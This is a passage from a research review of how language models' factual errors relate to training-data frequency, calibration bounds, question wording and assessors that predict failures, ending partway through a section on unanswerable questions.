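Both studies measured wrong answers, and neither invited the models to decline, so they don't show whether a model that lacks the answer will fabricate one. If a model declines more readily when it doesn't recognise a name, fabrication may be most likely for people the model has seen mentioned often enough to recognise but too rarely to learn much about, and less likely for the rarest entities.

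### What larger and newer models have changed

Mallen and colleagues found that larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion, and 19% for GPT-3. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models also improved steadily on rare facts, but very slowly. They extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who had the relevant text.

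Later experiments with small models also disagree. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained models of three sizes on the same Wikipedia text. The larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appear together in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) also trained models on Wikipedia and found the reverse. Its 360-million-parameter Llama model scored 32.7% on facts found in fewer than 1,024 sentences, compared with 29.1% for a 208-million-parameter model, but 85.4% on more common facts, compared with 88.7% for the smaller model. The type of test may explain the disagreement, because *From Data to Knowledge* had the models rank a list of possible answers, which can reveal partial knowledge that isn't enough for a model to produce the answer itself.

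Extrapolating from parameter counts also ignores improvements in training. Gottesman and colleagues measured 10.4% accuracy on PopQA for the open model OLMo-1B and 13.9% for its similarly sized successor, OLMo-2-1B. The leading models have advanced much further. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models about pairs of scientists, with web search disabled. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 correctly answered both check questions, one per scientist, for 87% of the pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 98%.

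In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that scaling has raised average performance but that failures persist on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge.

In Mallen and colleagues' tests, the correlation between accuracy and an entity's page views was weakest for small models, probably because they got nearly every question wrong. The correlation would also be weak for a model that got nearly every question right. Frequency should therefore predict best when a model knows a moderate share of the answers, and anyone using a frequency cutoff would have to refit it for each new model.

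### Why a calibrated model must get some rare facts wrong

There is also a theoretical reason to expect errors on rare facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training in how to respond to users. They focus on arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which a model could not work out from a general rule.

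Suppose ten documents each state one such fact. Fact A appears in four of them, fact B in three, and facts C, D and E in one each. Alan Turing and I. J. Good's estimate of the chance that the next document states a new fact is the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once, which is 3/10 here.

If about 30% of new documents state facts that the training data lack, a calibrated model should give about 30% of its probability to statements absent from that data. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. For a fact such as what someone ate for lunch, there are far more plausible false statements than true ones, so nearly all of that 30% goes to falsehoods.

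Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

S is the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once, M measures how far the model is from calibrated, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of documents. Ten documents are far too few for the bound to be informative, since the last term alone is 2.2. But suppose there are a million documents, 200,000 of which state a fact found nowhere else. If M is 0.03 and there are a million falsehoods for every true fact, then:

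hallucination rate ≥ 0.20 − 0.03 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 0.16

At least 16% of the statements of this kind that the model generates will be false.

To simplify, the proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from a fixed distribution, that each contains at most one fact, and that none contains an error. It also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely to be true than the others. It has the model generate text without a prompt, so the result applies to the model's output as a whole and not to any particular question.

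Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to prompts and to responses such as "I don't know". They start from an easier task, telling valid statements from errors in an even mixture of the two. A base model can do this if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Without prompts, the bound is:

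error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and δ is another measure of miscalibration. This version is more useful for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The third term in the 2023 formula is then 300/364, or about 0.82, which usually puts the bound below zero, whereas V/E in the 2025 formula is only about 0.003. If the model misclassifies 12% of birthday statements and δ is 0.02, at least 0.24 − 0.003 − 0.02, or about 22%, of the birthdays it generates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

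Neither bound means that a finished product must fabricate. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts ordinary text badly because people rarely write that. Training a model to abstain moves probability from unseen statements to refusals. This makes the model less calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, which raises M and lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate. In the million-document example, moving 20% of the probability would remove that guaranteed minimum.

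This training is often incomplete. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They blame benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", because developers who optimise for these tests reward guessing.

Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong when they appear more than once in the training data, but BLOOM-176B missed three quarters of the TriviaQA questions with about ten relevant documents. Real models therefore make many errors that the bound doesn't require, perhaps because they have limited capacity or don't learn enough from each mention.

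### Counting mentions in training text

Mentions of an entity are hard to count because it can have many names and share them with other entities. The method that needs the least computation is to search for strings of characters. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, did this for Dolma, the 11-terabyte collection of text used to train the OLMo models. They searched for all the names that Wikidata lists for each entity and added up the counts. An ordinary search for 100 entities took 20 hours. They then built an FM-index, a compressed version of the text that can be searched without reading all of it, which reduced the time to 20 minutes.

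String matching can't distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team or the animal. Entity linking tries to solve this by using the surrounding words to match each mention to a database entry, but it takes much longer. Kandpal and colleagues needed about three weeks on a 128-core machine to process 2.1 terabytes. Gottesman and colleagues combined entity linking with Wikipedia's own hyperlinks and a program that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. At least 97% of the passages they retrieved were about the right entity, even for entities with many mentions. With string matching, that share fell to 84% when they searched only for the main name, and to 27% when they included every alias and ignored capitalization.

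Researchers who want to count mentions of a fact rather than an entity usually look for the subject and the answer together. Kandpal and colleagues looked for both in the same document, Gottesman and colleagues in the same passage, and Christoph and colleagues in the same sentence. Gottesman and colleagues found that their passage count tracked accuracy on PopQA better than page views or mentions of the subject or answer alone.

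However, computing this measure requires knowing the correct answer, so it is useful for explaining errors but not for predicting them from the query.

| Count | Requires the model's training data? | Requires the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the subject under any name | Yes | No |
| Mentions of the subject under the name in the question | Yes | No |
| Mentions of the subject together with the answer | Yes | Yes |
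| Mentions of the subject in another, open collection | No | No |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | No | No |

### What to use when the training data are secret

For most commercial models, only the last two rows of the table are available. Counts from an open collection are probably a good substitute, because large collections of web text cover much the same subjects. Kandpal and colleagues compared how five collections ranked TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents. The Spearman correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 among the four largest collections and 0.87 to 0.91 between Wikipedia and the others. These figures may somewhat overstate the agreement, since TriviaQA mostly asks about well-covered facts and the researchers dropped questions for which they found no documents.

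He and colleagues used Dolma counts to sort facts for two newer models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, whose training data are undisclosed, and found the same frequency effects as in the OLMo models. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that an entity that is rare in Dolma is probably also rare in the training data of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

Page views are even easier to collect, and Mallen and colleagues could get them from Wikipedia without processing any text. But they measure how many people read about a subject, not how much people have written about it. An actor's page views can jump when a film comes out, while a finished model's training data stay the same.

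### Strong averages and weak individual predictions

Some studies report much higher correlations than Mallen and colleagues did. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the Dolma documents in which subject and answer appear together. They found a correlation of 0.93 between log frequency and the probability of a correct answer. But they calculated it from averages over groups of facts with similar frequencies, which hides most of the variation between individual facts.

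Frequency could completely explain differences in a model's average accuracy and still be a mediocre guide to whether it will get a particular question right. Suppose we sort questions into five equal groups by frequency, and the model's accuracy in them is 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The correlation between group and average accuracy is 1, but the correlation between group and whether the model gets an individual question right is only 0.28, and the AUROC is 0.66.

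Liu and colleagues also tried predicting whether the model would get each fact right. For each language, they chose the cutoff that worked best and predicted a correct answer for every fact above it. The accuracy of these predictions ranged from 60% in Spanish to 84% in Greek, and was 82% in English. But OLMo gets about 80% of the English facts right, so always predicting a correct answer would do nearly as well. They also chose the cutoffs using the same facts they used to measure accuracy, so the results look slightly better than they would on new facts.

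The best cutoff was 12 documents for Spanish, 108 for English and 3,485 for Arabic, so no single number works for every language. One reason is that knowledge can transfer between languages. OLMo often answered correctly in another language when a fact was rare in that language but common in English. This happened mostly for relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, but in languages that use the Latin alphabet it happened for a wider range of relations. Counting documents only in the user's language would wrongly flag many of these questions as likely fabrications.

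Christoph and colleagues' results also suggest that there is no natural cutoff. They fitted a curve in which the chance of a correct answer rises gradually with x, the number of sentences that mention both subject and answer:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

For their 360-million-parameter Llama model, α is 0.12. The curve predicts a 12% chance of a correct answer with no such sentences, 34% with ten and 62% with a thousand. These predictions are too low for common facts, as the model correctly answered 85% of those with at least 1,024 sentences, but accuracy does rise gradually as the number of sentences increases by several orders of magnitude.

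### The same fact under another name or in another order

Total mentions of an entity don't show whether the model can recognise it under the name the user chose. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same entity. They took the names from Wikipedia redirects, which lead readers from an alternative name to the right article. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes the alternative name worked better. The same model got the sport of the footballer José García Castro wrong but answered correctly when the question called him "Pepillo II".

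In 23.7% of cases on a version of PopQA with alternative entity names, changing the name changed whether Pythia-12B answered correctly. Across the 13 models, abbreviations and aliases did more harm than different spellings and punctuation, which did little.

Nishida and colleagues then measured how well the entity's total mentions and the mentions of the exact name each predict accuracy when the other is held constant. For Pythia-12B, the partial correlations with accuracy were 0.14 for the entity count and 0.07 for the name count. In the OLMo 2 family, the entity count's partial correlation fell from 0.13 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.06 in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the name count's rose from 0.05 to 0.08. A predictor should therefore probably use both counts, although each adds little once the other is known.

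Even the order of two names in a question can affect whether a model confirms a true fact. He et al. asked OLMo2-32B about relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage. They paired entities that appear at least 100,000 times in Dolma with ones that appear at most 1,000 times. The table shows the share of true facts that the model confirmed, by which entity came first.

| Relation | Common entity first | Rare entity first |
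|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Sibling | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Twin town | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Shared border | 14.7% | 14.1% |

OLMo2-13B, for example, confirmed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. He and colleagues suggest that the model mostly sees such facts in the first direction because well-known people more often appear as the subject of a sentence. When both entities were common, the order made no significant difference. A predictor that adds up the mentions of both names would give both versions of the Maradona question the same risk. All the facts tested were true, so these results measure the model's willingness to say "yes" as well as its knowledge.

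### What a model learns and forgets

A count of mentions also doesn't show when they appeared in training or how the text was worded. Gottesman and colleagues recorded which passages their 1-billion-parameter model saw at each point in training. They tested the model every 20,000 steps and looked at the facts it had encountered since the last test. It learned 8% of those that appeared one to ten times in that interval. It also forgot roughly 5% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times, although it learned more of these common facts overall.

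The wording of the mentions may be part of the reason. For common facts, the model more often answered correctly when a larger share of the passages named both entities explicitly instead of using phrases such as "the 47th president". The difference was small except for the most common facts, and there was none for the rarest. This is only a correlation from a small model trained on Wikipedia, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing indirect mentions with names to test whether the wording matters. Still, a model can be much more likely to remember one fact than another that its training data mention equally often.

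### When a well-known name is misleading

Frequency most clearly fails to predict fabrication when the entity is famous but the question is about something obscure, such as the name of a president's first piano teacher. The training data may mention the president millions of times and the teacher once. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject no longer correlated with accuracy. A predictor that counts only mentions of the subject would miss many errors on obscure questions about famous people.

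Shared names cause a similar problem. For a question about an obscure John Baker, string matching counts mentions of everyone with that name, which makes fabrication seem less likely than it is. Entity linking helps only if the question contains enough information to identify the right person.

Page views can also mislead for recent events. Someone who becomes prime minister after a model's training ends may have millions of page views and no mentions in the training data. Using page views from before the training cutoff would fix this case but wouldn't help with questions whose answer has changed. For example, the training data may contain thousands of documents that name a well-known country's previous leader, and this high count makes the model more likely to give an outdated answer when a user asks who leads the country.

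When a question compares two entities, a model can choose the wrong one because its training data mention that entity more often. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but OLMo 2's training data mention France about three times as often. Early in training, models tended to choose whichever entity they had seen more often. Later they tended to favour one position in the question, and they learned to compare the values only after that, if at all. The same phases appeared in models with 163 million parameters and in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion, though not every phase appeared for every task. In the small models, making all entities about equally common in the training text weakened the early preference, so frequency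 was probably its cause. The preference for common entities shrank with training but didn't disappear.

Hu and colleagues looked for a similar bias towards famous names in newer models and didn't find one. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The model is given only the two names and the description. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning effort from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%.

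Each scientist's fame score combined the page views, length and external links of their Wikipedia article. All eight models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what a bias toward famous names would produce. The error rate for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort was 8.2% in these cases and 13.5% in the others. This may be because the model has learned more about famous candidates and can more easily use the added fact to rule them out. The error rate was also lower for questions with at least one very famous candidate, at 5.1% compared with 10.9% for the rest.

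Fame was therefore still associated with fewer errors, as in the earlier studies, but it couldn't explain most of the remaining errors. In 53% of the cases that GPT-5.2 got wrong at high effort, it answered both check questions correctly when asked them separately, so it had the relevant facts but failed to use them to choose between the two scientists. Hu and colleagues designed the questions to provoke this kind of failure, so it is probably less common in ordinary use. Missing knowledge still mattered a great deal, since the model's error rate was 37% when it missed at least one check question and 6% when it got both right.

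## What the wording of the question reveals

The wording of a question can matter as well as the frequency of the entities it mentions, and wording is easier to inspect because this requires neither the training data nor access to the model. Some researchers label properties of questions, such as vagueness or negation, and test which ones correlate with wrong answers. Others train a classifier on the text of past questions without choosing the properties in advance.

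### The largest study of question wording

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, analysed 369,837 questions from 13 benchmarks. The questions come in three formats. In the extractive format, the model also gets a passage to take the answer from. In multiple choice it gets a list of options, and in the open-ended format it gets only the question.

The researchers chose 17 features that linguists think affect how well people understand a question. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o marked each feature as present or absent in each question, following a written definition and five examples. "Tell me about Tesla", for instance, lacks specificity because it could refer to the company, its cars or its shares. Standard software measured each question's length and grammatical structure.

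The same version of GPT-4o also answered the questions. Because it may have memorised benchmark questions along with their answers, Watson and colleagues had it paraphrase each question, kept the first six paraphrases that were close enough in meaning to the original, and had it answer each one once. They counted a question as safe if all six answers were right, borderline if one to three were wrong, and risky if four or more were wrong.

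| Format | Safe | Borderline | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 69.0% | 23.0% | 8.0% |
| Multiple choice | 47.0% | 29.9% | 23.1% |
| Open-ended | 33.4% | 22.0% | 44.5% |

To relate the features to these categories, they used ordinal regression, which is designed for outcomes that have an order but no exact distances between them:

log( P(riskier than k) / P(k or safer) ) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … − τₖ

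Here k is either "safe" or "borderline", each x is 1 if the question has that feature and 0 if not, each β is a fitted weight, and τₖ is the threshold for category k. A feature's odds ratio is e^β, the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds of a riskier category when the other features stay the same. The model assumes this factor is the same at both thresholds.

| Feature | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
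| Lack of specificity | 2.38 |
| Clause complexity (several subordinate clauses) | 1.76 |
| Negation | 1.36 |
| Excessive details | 1.28 |
| Anaphora ("he" or "this" with nothing to refer to) | 1.24 |
| Words with several meanings | 1.10 |
| Rare words | 1.10 |
| Named entities | 1.01 |
| Domain specificity | 1.00 |
| Clear intention | 0.85 |
| Answerability | 0.33 |

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Suppose a question has a 20% chance of being risky, or odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. If it also lacked specificity, the odds would rise to 0.25 × 2.38 ≈ 0.60, a probability of about 37%. Changing it from unanswerable to answerable would instead lower the odds to 0.25 × 0.33 ≈ 0.08, a probability of about 8%. The change in probability depends on the starting point, so lack of specificity would raise a 50% risk to about 70%.

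The named-entity label records only whether a question names someone or something, not how well known they are, so questions about Albert Einstein and an obscure botanist get the same label. The figure for named entities therefore need not contradict the evidence on entity frequency. Domain specificity has a similar problem, since the chemical symbol for gold and the melting point of a rare alloy both count as specialised knowledge.

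### How much the odds ratios can predict

A feature can have a large odds ratio and still be a poor predictor, especially if few questions have it or nearly all do. The rank correlations and counts that Watson and colleagues publish can be used to calculate how well single features rank questions. Given two questions in different risk categories, lack of specificity alone ranks the riskier one higher about 59% of the time, counting ties as half (an AUROC of 0.59). Most pairs are tied because only 18% of the questions lack specificity. Answerability does worse, at about 55%, because 93% of the questions count as answerable. Knowing only the format gives about 65%, better than either feature.

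The main coefficients kept their signs and roughly their sizes when the regression was refitted 13 times, leaving out a different dataset each time. This shows that no single dataset is responsible for the pattern, but it doesn't test how well the regression predicts results on a new dataset. That would require scoring each refitted model on the omitted dataset.

### Length, format and other complications

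The odds ratios in the table can be misleading because they come from a fit that ignores each question's dataset and format. Longer questions look safer in that fit, with an odds ratio of 0.81 for length, but among open-ended questions the risk rises with length.

The likely reason is that the measured length includes any passage that comes with the question. Extractive questions are therefore long, and they are also the safest. To see how this can reverse the result, suppose there are 1,000 open-ended and 1,000 extractive questions:

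| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 800 questions, 40% risky | 200 questions, 55% risky |
| Extractive | 100 questions, 8% risky | 900 questions, 8% risky |
| All together | 36% risky | 17% risky |

Within a single question format, longer questions never carry a lower risk of fabrication than shorter ones, but they look less than half as risky when the formats are combined. Combining formats may also explain why having more clauses, counted by software, seems to lower the risk (odds ratio 0.77), while clause complexity, labelled by GPT-4o, raises it.

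For a more careful comparison, Watson and colleagues estimated the probability that each question would have a given feature, based on its other features, dataset and format. They then compared questions that had similar probabilities but differed in whether they had the feature. Lack of specificity still raised the chance of a risky label by 20 to 21 percentage points. Clause complexity raised it by 8 to 10 points, anaphora by 6 to 7, and words with several meanings by less than 2.

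They couldn't do this for answerability. Only 34% of the questions had an estimated probability of being answerable between 5% and 95%. For the rest, the other features almost determine whether the question is answerable, so few comparable questions have the opposite label. The odds ratio of 0.33 is therefore an association, not evidence that making a question answerable would cut its risk that much. The label may also be partly circular, because its definition includes questions that widely known facts can answer, and GPT-4o may be more likely to label a fact widely known if it can answer the question. Experiments with deliberately unanswerable questions are a better test.

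Specificity may partly measure answerability too. Some of the open-ended questions come from SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about particular passages, but the model is not given those passages here. No one could answer a question such as "How many students enrolled that year?" without the passage. The question lacks specificity, but the underlying problem is the missing passage, which would make its meaning clear. Vague questions from real users may be less risky than these, or risky for other reasons.

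The measure of correctness is also an approximation. Each answer's score combines a language model's verdict on whether it is right (60% of the weight) with its character similarity (30%) and word overlap (10%) with the reference answer, and the cutoff is 0.5. The verdict alone decides every label, because a verdict of 1 gives a total of at least 0.6 and a verdict of 0 gives at most 0.4. An answer judged right therefore can't be marked wrong for its wording, such as "the Bard of Avon" instead of "Shakespeare". Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested the same combined score against human labels in *No One Size Fits All* and found an AUROC of 0.973, which suggests that the verdicts are mostly sound. However, the verdicts don't separate fabrications from other errors.

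The features also describe the original question, while the outcomes come from its paraphrases. A paraphrase usually keeps a question's vagueness but may remove its rare words or split up its clauses, so the study could underestimate how much these features matter. All the answers come from one 2024 model, and the size of the effects may be quite different for current models.

### Why an ambiguous question can look like a fabrication

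If a question has several correct answers, a model may give different ones each time without stating anything false. Suppose a benchmark includes the question "When did London host the Olympics?" and lists only 2012 as correct, although the city also hosted them in 1908 and 1948. If a model answers 2012 in four of ten samples and each of the other years in three, its measured error rate will be 60%. A predictor trained on these results would learn that such questions lead to fabrication, although every answer was true.

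Measures of disagreement between answers have the same problem. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and sums −p × ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. For the Olympics question it is about 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. If a model invents a date and repeats it ten times, there is only one group and the entropy is zero.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested semantic entropy on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions with more than one accepted answer. Semantic entropy detected GPT-5.4's wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.62. Among the AmbigQA questions that models answered wrongly, 39% had sampled answers that all meant the same thing. The share reached 99% for questions about synthetic financial texts. Accepting several answers keeps the benchmark from marking true answers as false,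 but disagreement among sampled answers is still a poor signal of error.

Vagueness can raise a question's measured risk in three ways. The model may invent the missing details, correctly answer a different interpretation, or ask what the user meant, which a benchmark with a fixed reference answer will usually mark as wrong. Only the first is fabrication, so a vagueness flag doesn't give the probability that the model will make something up. The flag is still useful in all three cases if the system responds by asking for clarification.

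### How rephrasing changes the answer

If vague or complicated wording causes errors, rewriting the question should reduce them. Cho and colleagues tested this by having one version of GPT-4o rewrite questions before GPT-4o answered them. They used the same 13 benchmarks in 16 combinations of dataset and format. The table gives the average accuracy across the combinations.

| How the question was rewritten | Accuracy |
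|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.681 |
| Paraphrase | 0.682 |
| Simplify | 0.682 |
| Resolve ambiguities | 0.661 |
| Define technical terms | 0.658 |
| Add relevant details | 0.619 |
| Best learned choice of rewrite, without features | 0.756 |
| Best learned choice of rewrite, with the 17 features | 0.766 |

No single type of rewrite helped noticeably, and adding details lowered accuracy by 6 points. Vagueness may still cause errors. The rewriting model had only the original question, so it had to guess missing details, such as the year or place, that the user would have known. A wrong guess produces a precise question about something the user didn't mean.

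The last two rows come from bandit algorithms, which try different rewrites and increasingly use those that have led to correct answers. The best one, which also took the question's 17 features into account, got an average accuracy of 0.766. An algorithm that ignored the features reached 0.756, so the top score isn't strong evidence that the features show which rewrite a question needs. The 0.756 is odd, because an algorithm that doesn't look at the question should do no better on average than the best single rewrite, which got 0.682. Some difference in how the fixed and learned rewrites were tested may account for most of the gap. The features seem to add about 1 point over the best algorithm without them, or 4 points over the winning algorithm's own version without them.

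A model's average accuracy can also stay stable while many of its individual answers change. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave models the same multiple-choice questions in different arrangements, for example with the options in another order. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, the open model GPT-NeoX-20B changed its answer to 52% of the questions, while its overall accuracy stayed at about 29%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, it changed only 23% of its answers. Many of its errors there were persistent, meaning that it chose the same false answer however the question was arranged.

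Ganesh and colleagues found that existing methods for detecting hallucination mostly measure whether a model is consistent, not whether it is correct. A predictor trained on the text of past questions can in principle also learn about errors the model makes consistently, because its labels come from checking the model's answers against the truth.

### A classifier trained to recognise bad questions

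HalluciBot is an early example of such a predictor. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024) built it in *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, using the same 369,837 questions later used in the study of 17 features. GPT-3.5 rewrote each question in five ways and answered all six versions, at a temperature of 1 to encourage variety. The researchers labeled a question "yes", meaning likely to cause a hallucination, if any of the six answers failed to match the reference. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model that classifies text, to predict the label from the original question and a tag giving its format. Once trained, HalluciBot doesn't need to call GPT-3.5.

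The label is strict because one wrong answer in six attempts is enough for a "yes". A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of making at least one error in six attempts. HalluciBot's training therefore treats a question that the model usually gets right much like one it always gets wrong. In the test set, a fifth of the "yes" questions had only one wrong answer.

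HalluciBot classified 69.5% of the test questions correctly, with an F1 score of 76.0%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged questions that were labeled "yes" (meaning they led to an error), with recall, the share of "yes" questions that were flagged. About 59% of the test questions were labeled "yes", so a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 59% of the time and have an F1 of 74%. HalluciBot improves on that baseline by 10 points in accuracy but by less than 2 in F1. It flagged 83% of the questions that led to an error, but also about half of those that didn't.

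Here too, the format seems to account for much of the performance. Adding the format tag raised accuracy from 64% to 73% on the validation set, which mixes all three formats. On the test set, where 94% of the questions are multiple choice, it raised accuracy only from 66% to 69%.

Watson and colleagues also used HalluciBot to choose between rewritten questions and report 95.7% accuracy on multiple choice. This measure is generous, because a question counts as correct if any of several generated answers matches the reference. Rewriting the flagged questions without HalluciBot's guidance gave 92.9% on the same measure.

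### Assessors built on question embeddings

The assessor HalluciBot works directly on the question's text. Many other assessors use embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors. A simple classifier then learns which regions of this vector space contain questions the target model tends to get wrong. If the target model got most questions about contract law wrong, a new question about contract law will have a similar vector and get a high risk score.

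An assessor has to be retrained for each new model, which can take tens of thousands of graded answers. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, reused the results of older models instead. They described each model by which of about 100 reference questions it got right, then trained a single assessor on many pairs of models and questions. The assessor received the model's description along with the question's embedding or its similarity to the reference questions. To predict a new model's performance, one only has to test it on the reference questions.

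One of the study's two test collections contains 37,529 reasoning questions. For this collection, the assessor was trained on data from older OpenAI models and tested on four versions of GPT-4. On questions similar to the training questions, it did only slightly worse than assessors fitted to each new model with about 26,000 graded answers. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. Both types of assessor were much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question.

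*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for assessors that includes the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. The paper combines four ways of turning questions into vectors with three classifiers, which makes 12 assessors per model and 492 model-assessor pairs. Most of the assessors were close to chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. *PredictaBoard* also cites a test by the researcher Nicholas Carlini in which people's guesses about whether GPT-4 would succeed were only marginally better than chance.

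PredictaBoard scores each model and assessor together, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless. It rejects questions, starting with those the assessor rates riskiest, and plots the model's accuracy on the rest as an accuracy-rejection curve. The curve gives the predictably valid region, the largest share of questions the pair can accept while keeping errors within a chosen limit.

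For example, suppose an assessor ranks ten questions from safest to riskiest, and the model gets the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth wrong. If users tolerate 20% errors, the system can accept the first six questions, which include one error, so the predictably valid region is 60%. Adding the seventh would raise the error rate to 29%. At a tolerance of 10%, the system can accept only the first three, and the region is 30%.

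The actual results showed a similar drop. The most accurate model got 75% of the questions right without any rejection, so even a weak assessor could raise accuracy to 80%, and the best pairs accepted a good share of the questions at that level. At 90% accuracy the share fell sharply, and above 95% it was close to zero for every pair. On this evidence, an assessor that uses only embeddings can remove some of the worst questions but can't identify a large set that the model almost always gets right.

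### Rating what a question demands

Embeddings summarize a question's overall meaning and may leave out what makes it difficult. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model rate each question's difficulty directly. They wrote 18 scales, from 0 to 5 and above, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and understanding other people's beliefs. A nineteenth scale measures how hard the answer is to guess, since guessing is easier with four options than with none. A puzzle that asks where a character will look for an object moved without her knowledge may rate a 4 for understanding beliefs and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

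The same scales also describe models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, so one can compare a question's demands with the model's abilities. If a question requires level 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, even if it is strong on the other scales. To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on the 19 ratings.

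They tested it on 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, alongside two assessors that used the question's text. The averages in the table give more weight to more accurate models. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and observed success rates.

| Assessor | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on 19 demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Random forest on averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.03 |
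| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the question text | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The demand ratings predict as well as the fine-tuned language model and are better calibrated. Training on them took four seconds for each target model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. However, a language model has to rate every new question before the assessor can score it. The ratings are graded, unlike the 17 yes-or-no features in the other study. The amount of specialised knowledge a question requires may be a good predictor of its risk, even though classifying it as specialised or not helps little.

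All three assessors, including the one that used simple word vectors, did far better than those in PredictaBoard. This is probably mainly because their questions came from twenty benchmarks that differ widely in difficulty, so an assessor can score well by recognising which benchmark a question resembles. The PredictaBoard results above come from MMLU-Pro alone. The word-vector assessor seems to have relied heavily on recognising benchmarks, because it did no better than guessing on those left out of its training. An AUROC from a mixed collection may therefore greatly overstate how well an assessor can tell apart the questions in a single application, such as a legal help line.

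### When only an interface is available

As Pawar and colleagues note, paid interfaces return text and sometimes the probabilities of its tokens, but not the activations. When they requested the probabilities of five candidates for each token from GPT-5.4, they received only one. The text and probabilities also arrive with the answer, too late for a warning.

An assessor avoids these restrictions, and any customer who has graded a model's answers to past questions can build one without the company's help. Grading is most of the work, and the grades can go out of date because companies often replace their models. Testing each new version on about 100 reference questions reduces that work, provided that results for other models are available and the new questions resemble the old ones.

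An assessor learns to predict whatever outcome its developers record, but the studies above recorded only whether answers were right. Developers who recorded abstentions separately could train an assessor to predict false answers alone. For a model such as Gemini 4 Carbon, which declines most of the questions it can't answer, predicting false answers is very different from predicting the lack of a right answer.

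## Questions that have no answer to give

Answerability was one of the strongest wording signals in Watson and colleagues' benchmark data, but it was hard to separate from a question's other features. Researchers can study it more directly by building questions that have no correct answer.

When a question has no answer, the model cannot have learned one, so the risk of fabrication depends only on whether the model answers anyway. These questions are also easier to score, because any specific answer is wrong and graders don't need a reference answer.

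### Five causes

| Cause | Example | A good reply |
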